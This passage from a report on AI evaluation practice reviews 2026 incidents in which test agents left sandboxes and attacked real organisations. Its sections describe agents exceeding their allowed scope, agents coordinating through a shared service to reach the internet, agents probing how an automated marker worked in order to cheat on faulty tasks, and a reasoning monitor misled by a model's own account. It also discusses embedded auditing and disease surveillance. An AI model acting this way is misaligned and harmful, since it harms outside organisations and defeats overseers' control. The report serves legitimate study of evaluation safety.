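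The test's own scoring did not reveal the problem either. On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system, and the evaluation staff then read what the agent had been doing. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. UK AISI says monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught it sooner.

The figures are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The actions came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of Sol's 35, but most were part of a single agent's sustained effort. Later agents also found and used things an earlier one had left online. In several runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope, but some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. OpenAI adds that the prompt specified which networks the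 agents could attack but not how they could use the internet. UK AISI couldn't determine to what extent the agents believed the scenario was fictional.

The incident did give testers a combination to look for. Two months later, UK AISI published the simulations in which Astra invented identities. Help Net Security quotes the institute as saying that information from earlier incidents is "a valuable tool for assessing model behaviour". But such information helps only with combinations that have already occurred. UK AISI says that how to find failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

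## Failures that spread through shared infrastructure

UK AISI's agents acted against real people in July 2026 through an internet connection that the institute had deliberately given them. That month, Anthropic discovered that some tests built by the security company Irregular had an unintended internet connection. The company tests models for several large developers, and models from four of them had used the connection to break into real organisations.

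In a common-cause failure, one fault makes several supposedly separate checks fail together. Such failures are probably the most serious drawback of sharing infrastructure. A mistake by a tester that four companies use can affect all four, rather than just one company as with a private test network.

### One tester and four developers

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. This prompted Anthropic to begin checking its own cyber tests two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had entered real systems. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known that the connection was open.

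OpenAI disclosed a similar case on 4 August. Meta disclosed one next and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted on Willison's technology blog. Google said nothing publicly until September, when it confirmed a newspaper report that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. By then Anthropic had found a fourth case of its own, which its first search had missed.

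| Developer | Model | What the model did | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Broke into outside systems in January | September |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name | 30 July |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | 30 July |
| Anthropic | Unnamed research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | 30 July |
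| OpenAI | Not named | Attacked a website that shared the fictional target's name | 4 August |
| Meta | Muse Spark | Exploited a vulnerability at another company | Early August |
| Google | Gemini | Entered three companies' systems in May, including one that shared the fictional target's name | September |

People disagree about whether these cases had one cause. Irregular attributed the cases known at the time to "a single evaluation scenario" in its August post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, and said they weren't materially separate incidents. But in Anthropic's account, each of the first three incidents came from a different fictional scenario. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

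The statements do agree about the internet connection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all blamed a misconfiguration that gave their models access, and Irregular later said Gemini's case had the same cause, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). A name clash was a second cause, but it explains fewer of the cases. Irregular invented a company for one test without noticing that a real website used the name, and models from several customers attacked that site. The clash had nothing to do with Mythos 5's software package.

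It is fair to call the open connection a common-cause failure across four developers. However, Irregular hasn't published how many incidents there were, when they happened or what the faulty setting was, so outsiders can't tell whether one wrong setting caused all the incidents or the same staff made similar mistakes several times. Anthropic also mentions a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, which could happen again with a different supplier.

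### Why nobody noticed for months

The earliest known case happened in January, and Anthropic identified it in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

Irregular gives two reasons why the problem was hard to see. Models in a cyber test are supposed to attack things, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do. The real attacks were also rare. They occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the rate was exactly one in 10,000, a developer with 5,000 runs would have only about a 39% chance of having at least one case in its logs. A tester with 20,000 runs from four such developers would have about an 86% chance. Irregular was therefore better placed than any one customer to find the problem, but Anthropic found it first. Justin Elze of the security consultancy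 TrustedSec told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before it offered to test models.

Sharing a tester did help once somebody had found the fault. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, and Irregular says it informed all the affected developers by the end of the month. If each developer had used a different tester, Google might not have known to look for its own cases from May. But telling the developers didn't ensure that the public was told. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended, with Gemini stopping by itself each time.

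Irregular has since disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to keep checking whether its invented companies share names with real ones. Woodward pointed out that rechecking would directly address the problem only if a real company began using the name after Irregular had designed the test, and Irregular hasn't said whether that happened. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they can run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google's Heather Adkins said her company had worked with its partner on changes to the testing process. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* notes that Irregular gave few details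 about how it had fixed the original problem.

The open connection only partly explains the incidents, because the models also chose to use it. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It has since concluded that the models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The unnamed research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it usually kept attacking when Anthropic reran it from earlier points.

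### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's own incident also involved shared infrastructure, in this case inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, with weaker safeguards than its customers' models have. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access, but the sandboxes all relied on one internal service to install software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents found ways to use that service to leave one another messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

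OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart but, as METR understands it, the designers of the software service hadn't built it to stop users from seeing each other's activity.

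The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated marker worked. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in ExploitGym, so they could pass only by cheating. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Hundreds of agents had the same reason to cheat because the test was faulty, and the shared service let them do it together. The attack couldn't have improved their scores, since OpenAI wasn't using the marking rule that worried them.

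METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also lacked records of a small part of the activity, so the totals are approximate.

Dividing the staff by harm wouldn't have done much to prevent the attack if the biology and cyber teams had kept using the same software service. This was already a specialist cyber test, run by one company. Giving each run its own copy of the service would have made it much harder for the agents to find each other.

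Better sharing of information might have helped too. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the service. The leaders who handled the crash didn't understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. Within days, the agents had set up another board.

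OpenAI also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires these monitors for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

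### How much a second evaluator adds

Shared causes of failure matter most when people rely on a second check to catch what the first missed. Suppose two evaluators each miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they both miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

Suppose half of each evaluator's misses come from a cause they share, such as a faulty sandbox. That cause makes both of them miss the flaw 10% of the time. In the other 90% of cases, each evaluator must miss it about 11.1% of the time for separate reasons to reach its overall miss rate of 20%, because 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.111) = 0.2. Both miss it for separate reasons in 0.9 × 0.111², or about 1.1%, of all cases. In total, both miss the flaw about 11.1% of the time, nearly three times the 4% for unrelated evaluators.

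| Share of misses with a common cause | Two evaluators both miss | Three evaluators all miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 10.1% |
| All | 20.0% | 20.0% |

If half the misses have a common cause, hiring a third evaluator with the same weakness reduces the risk by only one percentage point, while fixing the sandbox would reduce it far more.

These percentages are invented, and sharing could also make each evaluator better. But the improvement would have to be large to make up for the lost independence. If half of the misses still had a common cause, each evaluator's miss rate would have to fall from 20% to about 7.7% for the pair to do as well as two independent evaluators that each miss 20%.

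That comparison assumes two evaluators, but Reuel and colleagues found that independent checks are rare. If only one evaluator tests for some harm, there is no independence to lose, and a shared tool that halves that evaluator's miss rate is a clear gain. Common causes are therefore most dangerous in fields such as cyber, where several organisations already test the same models and developers might take their agreement as reassurance.

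Failures can also share a cause other than software. After the Irregular incidents, Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught them. The monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The monitor was supposed to be a separate check on the model, but it relied on the model's own account of events. Other safeguards did better, including monitors that can block an action as it happens.

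### When a shared test becomes a target

A test can also become less reliable as more people use it. Its questions and answers spread across the internet and may end up in the training data for new models, which researchers call contamination. Developers may also deliberately train on similar questions, since customers and investors look at the scores. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies could be training on it. They could also have built better models, and the scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

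Suppose a model can really solve 60% of the problems in a 100-question test but has memorised the answers to 25 of them. It gets those 25 right and 60% of the other 75, for a score of 70. Four evaluators who used the same questions would all report about 70, and their agreement would seem to confirm the inflated score.

When a model has learned the contents of a test, the consequences depend on what the test measures. If it has memorised the answers to a test of dangerous knowledge, it looks more capable than it is, so a developer may restrict it unnecessarily. It is worse if a model has learned to refuse the particular requests in a safety test, because it then looks safer than it is.

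Evaluators often respond by keeping some questions private. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (October 2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues used a simulation to explore how this might affect a whole market. Six developers compete over 40 monthly rounds, each dividing its budget between research, safety and product work. An evaluator publishes scores on 13 benchmarks, and customers, funders and a regulator react. Language models made the decisions for the developers, funders and regulator in one set of runs, and fixed rules made them in another.

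The simulated models have six abilities, including reasoning, coding and knowledge, and each benchmark weights them differently. Customers choose a developer partly by its scores, but their satisfaction depends on its true abilities and on what they need. Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a benchmark's score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark most closely matched.

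In the runs with language models, the gap narrowed on ten of the 13 benchmarks and widened on three when all of them went from public to private. In the runs with fixed rules, it narrowed on nine and widened on four. The gap widened in both sets of runs on the benchmarks for instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning.

The gap changed because the private questions tested a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. As a simplified example, suppose a model scores 40 for knowledge and 60 for reasoning. A public medical test that is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning gives it 47 (26 + 21). If the private version is split evenly, the model scores 50, three points higher, even though it is no more useful to doctors.

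When Dave and colleagues kept the mix the same and changed only the secrecy, the consistent pattern disappeared. In the runs with fixed rules, the different mix accounted for 93–96% of the change in the gap, and on 11 of the 13 benchmarks they detected no effect from changes in the developers' abilities. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about whether secrecy stops developers from training to the test, and is more useful as a warning that hidden questions may measure something different from the visible ones.

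Even that warning needs checking against real benchmarks. Dave and colleagues chose the benchmarks' weights themselves, and four of the 13 results would have changed direction if they had counted only the customers who cared most about safety. They also left out the internal tests that developers use for release decisions. They say the simulation is a way to generate hypotheses and does not predict any real market.

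Another drawback of private questions is that fewer people can find the mistakes in them. The wrong file name in the third international joint exercise was in a public benchmark, so any other user could have spotted it too. If one organisation holds a private test, everyone who uses its scores depends on that organisation to catch the errors.

### Would separate systems do better?

Defenders of shared infrastructure can reply that separate systems often fail in the same way without anybody noticing the pattern. Good evidence for this comes from the summer of 2026, when agents from three separate systems (OpenAI's sandboxes, Irregular's test environments and UK AISI's cyber ranges) acted against real organisations. The technical causes were different. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, Irregular left a connection open by accident, and UK AISI allowed internet access but gave unclear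 rules about using it. In each case, though, the people running the tests had too little real-time monitoring of the agents.

Three government institutes found their software problem in 2024 through independent replication, but replication catches only faults that the set-ups don't share. If two evaluators use a task with the wrong file name, both will get the wrong result. Someone would have to write a different test of the same ability to expose the error.

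Using varied tools costs money. In the earlier example with invented numbers, separate systems cost 60 units and a common platform cost 38. Adding a second platform would cost 10 more units, and adapting all four tests to it would cost another 8. That would bring the total to 56 and eliminate nearly all the saving. Evaluators could reasonably reserve the second platform for tests whose results might determine whether a system is released.

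Separate environments are a cheaper option, in which several teams use the same code, such as Inspect, but run their own copies on their own networks. A wrong network setting would then affect only one team, although a bug in the code could still affect all of them. It also matters who sets up the copies. If Irregular had built a separate environment for each customer from one faulty template, every customer would still have had the open connection.

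The customers could have tested the connection themselves. Anthropic says careful checks of every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A developer can at least try to reach an outside website from the test machine, which takes minutes and doesn't require a second platform. This check is independent as long as the developer doesn't just take the tester's word for the result.

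Investigators can also become shared infrastructure. METR has agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, after examining OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. It can compare the two companies, but anything its methods miss could go unnoticed at both. METR also acknowledges that, in some judgement calls in its OpenAI report, it partly considered whether companies would invite outsiders in again, though it stands by its conclusions.

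## Combined designs, and what disease surveillance shows about them

Most of the recent proposals keep the specialist teams but have them share some infrastructure, such as access to a company or rules for reporting. They don't change the biology team's questions or the cyber team's simulated networks. African health ministries tried a similar compromise in disease surveillance starting in 1998, so there is some evidence about how such an arrangement works over decades.

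### Three proposals for a common layer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine a whole company as well as its models. They would assess four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Most developers' safety frameworks cover less. Auditors would examine the company's software, hardware and management together, because testing one part can be misleading about the whole. For example, a model might refuse every hacking request in a test while the company's staff run an unrestricted copy on a badly protected server.

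Few organisations know enough to do all this, so the proposal allows auditors to form consortia or hire subcontractors. An accreditation scheme would endorse auditors for particular specialities. A biosecurity group could then test for biological risks as part of a wider audit, with the same access rules and report structure as everyone else.

The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they see more private information and assess risks across the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. These levels avoid the problem with a combined danger score, because a biology audit and a cyber audit could both be at level 2 without anyone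 claiming that their results measure the same thing.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, proposes placing evaluators inside an AI company, with access like that of employees who do similar work. It recommends that they first examine how the company monitors its AI agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models have aims their developers didn't intend. An agent with too many permissions is a problem whether it is working on chemistry or software. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The company would have to give a reason for refusing them information.

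The method has had one encouraging trial. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring agents and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. But someone could do all the minimum work the paper recommends and learn little about whether a model helps novices make viruses. The paper focuses on risks from companies' internal use of AI, and says evaluators should later look more widely for "unknown unknowns".

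*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways to develop a test: a government writes it itself, works with a contractor, gives a grant to an outside group, or leaves it to an AI company. The paper applies nine criteria in two steps to find developers who are both capable and suitable. A company may have the best information about its model, for instance, but also the strongest interest in a reassuring result. For a test of nuclear risks, secrecy law would probably rule out most candidates, whatever their motives.

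| Proposal | What evaluators would share | What would stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Access rules, accreditation, assurance levels and report structure | Specialists' tests for particular risks |
| *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* | Access to a company's systems, staff and records, and checks on how it controls its agents | Tests of what outsiders could do with a model |
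| Thurnherr and colleagues | Public tools, guidelines, accreditation and help in arranging access to companies | The choice of who writes each test |

The Oxford criteria are useful for assigning a test only after somebody has decided that it should exist. An auditor with a broad remit is more likely to notice a missing test, especially if the auditor can choose what to measure, as *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends. The EU Code's open-ended track asks companies to look for such gaps themselves.

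Broader assessments are also harder to do well. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who contributed to both *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, told NPR that results become more variable as testers move from a model to a system and then to several interacting agents. "It's a mess," she said. A whole-company audit could therefore cover more risks but provide less information about each, which is a good reason to keep specialist tests inside the audit.

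### What the companies had delivered by early December

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support. Later that month, several developers signed a White House accord pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

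Anthropic has gone furthest with METR. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what was redacted.

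OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms vary a good deal, and thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Company | Evaluator | Work | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assesses the company's risks, incidents and practices | Employee-like access, and publishes without approval |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | Reviews the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow access, and needs approval to publish |
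| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Tests models, safeguards and alignment | Still being negotiated in October |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Checks whether models could secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Looks for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a study of monitoring still to be agreed |
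| OpenAI | Transluce | Reviews the quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer study planned for 2027 |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Studies what happens inside models during training | Mainly informs OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's pilots all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None covers manipulation by customers or the social harms that developers' release reports often omit. At Anthropic, the biology specialist has much less access than the generalist. So far, then, the companies have given the most access to evaluators who study loss of control, and the promised common layer covers only some of the harms.

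Transluce's pilot could still help with coverage, because it looks for what OpenAI's own tests leave out. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the pilot will examine how well those tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Manipulation here means something a model does during its work, so the pilot may reveal little about political persuasion. Transluce announced the agreement on 13 November, so a six-week study couldn't have finished before late December.

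Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more structured method, in which the evaluator tries to prove or disprove a developer's safety claims. One claim Apollo will check at OpenAI is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. It will look for evidence in training, safety tests and real internal work, which is better than questioning a finished model. But the method only tests claims the developer has made, so finding harms outside those claims still takes a separate search.

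### Access, independence and money

Critics say that OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's promise, a reaction summed up in the headline of NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which employees the team speaks to. The magazine discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' own announcements support much of its account. Apollo Research says that OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

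Interviews are a particular weakness because Apollo Research can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi suggests that staff may also be reluctant to talk because OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week, after Altman had already promised them far more.

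OpenAI can reply that these are pilots and that outsiders could leak valuable secrets. Its terms also give Apollo Research some protections. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and if OpenAI refuses to confirm an employee's statement, Apollo can say so. Still, METR's arrangement at Anthropic suggests that a developer can allow more access than OpenAI's terms do and still protect its secrets. Reuters had reported that both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open during them.

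The objection about independence applies to Anthropic as well. More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it examines. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts that condition with the business Accenture already does with Anthropic. Anthropic argues that Accenture understands how businesses use AI, which is true but doesn't remove the conflict of interest. METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, better answers the objection, provided it has the staff to check the same things.

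The letter also asks companies to embed several organisations with different specialities and to let them publish their disagreements. This would reduce the risk of common-cause failure. But the companies choose all their evaluators, so they could still avoid those most likely to raise awkward subjects. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard terms to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between jobs at auditors and jobs at AI companies.

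The funding problem is harder to fix. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture say they each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, about 20 times the budget of the US government's testing centre. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, although Anthropic says in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

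With a pooled fund, an evaluator wouldn't lose its income by embarrassing one company. The fund could also pay for tests of harms that no company wants to sponsor, which would address one of the most likely causes of coverage gaps. Whoever ran it would need a rule for spending on neglected subjects, or the money might go to biology and cyber again. No such fund exists yet for embedded evaluations, and the whole arrangement remains voluntary. In December, thezvi reported in *AI #197* that Amodei had published a second essay on what legislation should include.

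### One surveillance system for many diseases

African governments once tracked infectious diseases largely through separate programmes. Polio, measles and Guinea worm could each have its own forms, staff and foreign donors, and a nurse in a small clinic had to report to every programme. In 1998 the countries of the World Health Organization's African region adopted Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response (IDSR) to combine much of this work.

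IDSR kept separate tests for each disease. Health workers used different definitions for suspected cases of cholera and measles, and laboratories looked for different organisms. The programmes were meant to share reporting forms, training, supervision, laboratories and outbreak response teams. The AI proposals recommend a similar arrangement.

Evaluations of IDSR usually measure completeness, the share of expected reports that arrive, and timeliness, the share that arrive by the deadline. Lukwago, Nanyunja and colleagues (2013), in *The implementation of Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response in Uganda*, found that reporting by districts rose from 49% in 2001 to 85% in 2007. Timeliness improved, then worsened. The share of local health facilities that analysed their own data on at least one disease rose from 10% to 47%.

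Over the same period, the share of Ugandan patients who died fell from 7% to 2% for cholera and from 16% to 4% for meningitis. Lukwago and colleagues think better responses to outbreaks were the most likely reason. But they had no comparison group, so better treatment or milder outbreaks could explain part of the change.

Fall, Rajatonirina and colleagues (2019) reported in *Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response (IDSR) strategy* that 44 of the region's 47 countries were using IDSR by the end of 2017. In 32 countries, at least 80% of reporting units met the standard for timeliness and completeness. But 19 years after the region adopted IDSR, only 12 countries had extended it to at least 90% of their local facilities. A national report can therefore look complete while many clinics remain outside the system.

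IDSR was cheap in the three countries studied in *Cost analysis of an integrated disease surveillance and response system* (Somda, Meltzer and colleagues, 2009). Between 2002 and 2005, its activities added average costs of $0.02 per person in Mali, $0.04 in Burkina Faso and $0.16 in Eritrea. The study didn't estimate what separate programmes would have cost for the same work, so it can't show that integration saved money.

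A later study by Somda and colleagues, *Modeling the Cost-Effectiveness of the Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response (IDSR) System* (2010), looked for benefits in Burkina Faso. After the country introduced IDSR, meningitis outbreaks typically peaked two weeks sooner, and there were fewer cases. If IDSR caused the reduction, it cost about $23 per case prevented. However, the number of meningitis cases varies a lot from year to year, so comparing two periods can't separate the effect of surveillance from chance.

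The failures were mostly practical. In *Challenges with the implementation of an Integrated Disease Surveillance and Response (IDSR) system*, Phalkey, Yamamoto and colleagues (2015) reviewed evaluations from poorer countries and found unreliable funding, weak laboratories, too little supervision and high staff turnover. Clinics that sent in reports often heard nothing back. A shared reporting form is of little use if the nearest laboratory can't identify the disease, and people may stop filling it in if nobody responds.

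The Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed these weaknesses. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had all adopted IDSR, but the epidemic began in Guinea around December 2013 and laboratories didn't identify the virus until March 2014. All three countries had very weak health systems, so separate programmes might have done no better. But the epidemic shows that a government can adopt an integrated system and still miss an unexpected disease for months.

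### Polio staff against Ebola

Nigeria controlled Ebola in 2014 partly with people and methods from a programme for a single disease, polio. In 2012 the country had set up a polio emergency operations centre, where the government and its foreign partners worked under one management. On 20 July 2014 a sick traveller from Liberia landed in Lagos, a city of well over ten million people.

Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues describe Nigeria's response in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak — Nigeria, July–September 2014*. The government created an Ebola centre modelled on its polio centre and put the polio centre's deputy manager, Faisal Shuaib, in charge. It also brought in 40 doctors who had trained in epidemiology and were working on polio. Responders identified 894 people who might have been exposed and made about 18,500 visits to check them for symptoms. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths, and the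 WHO declared the outbreak over in October.

Shuaib led the response and then the paper about it, so he had reasons to see the response favourably, but there is little doubt that the number of cases was small. Nigeria was also fortunate that the traveller was visibly ill when he arrived and that hospital staff suspected Ebola and kept him there. Laboratories in the country could test for the virus.

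The polio programme contributed managers, trained staff and experience of tracing people, but its tests for polio were no help in detecting Ebola. This example supports shared organisations but is not evidence for shared measurement. It also complicates the case against specialisation, since donors had paid for this capacity because they cared about one disease. A well-funded biology or cyber team might likewise be the best source of staff when an AI system causes an unfamiliar kind of harm, if its managers can release people quickly.

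### How far the comparison goes

Evaluators could copy several features of IDSR without merging their tests. They could use a common incident form to record what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed, before anyone classifies the incident as cyber or persuasion. A shared sandbox resembles a shared laboratory, where specialists run different tests in the same building. The failures in Africa suggest that a plan for common software should also include paid supervision and replies to people who report problems, both of which are easy to leave out.

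Both fields also face unknown threats. Many IDSR countries have added event-based surveillance, in which people report something unusual, such as several unexplained deaths in a village, without naming a disease. General monitoring of AI serves a similar purpose. Neither identifies the cause by itself, so the report still has to reach a specialist who can investigate.

But a health ministry can usually order a clinic to report cholera, whereas AI developers own the models and most of the records, and largely decide who sees them. Australia wouldn't have learned of the break-in at its Medicare site any sooner with a better reporting form, because OpenAI had the information and took weeks to pass it on. A common reporting system for AI would depend on legal duties or enforceable contracts much more than IDSR did.

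Completeness is also harder to measure for AI evaluation than for disease surveillance. A health ministry knows roughly how many clinics it has, so it can count the missing reports. Nobody has an equivalent list of the evaluations a developer should have run or the incidents it should have reported. Regulators could create part of that list by requiring developers to report, for each of an agreed set of harms, either an evaluation result or the reason they don't have one.

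Models also change much faster than most diseases. Doctors can use a good measles test for years, but a new AI model may solve last year's cyber range at the first attempt or recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI may well release another model before Apollo Research finishes its four-month assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that findings expire automatically when the facts behind them change, and that new reviews follow major releases or incidents. Access agreements and reporting rules can last longer than any one test, so it makes sense to settle them in advance and let specialists keep replacing the tests.
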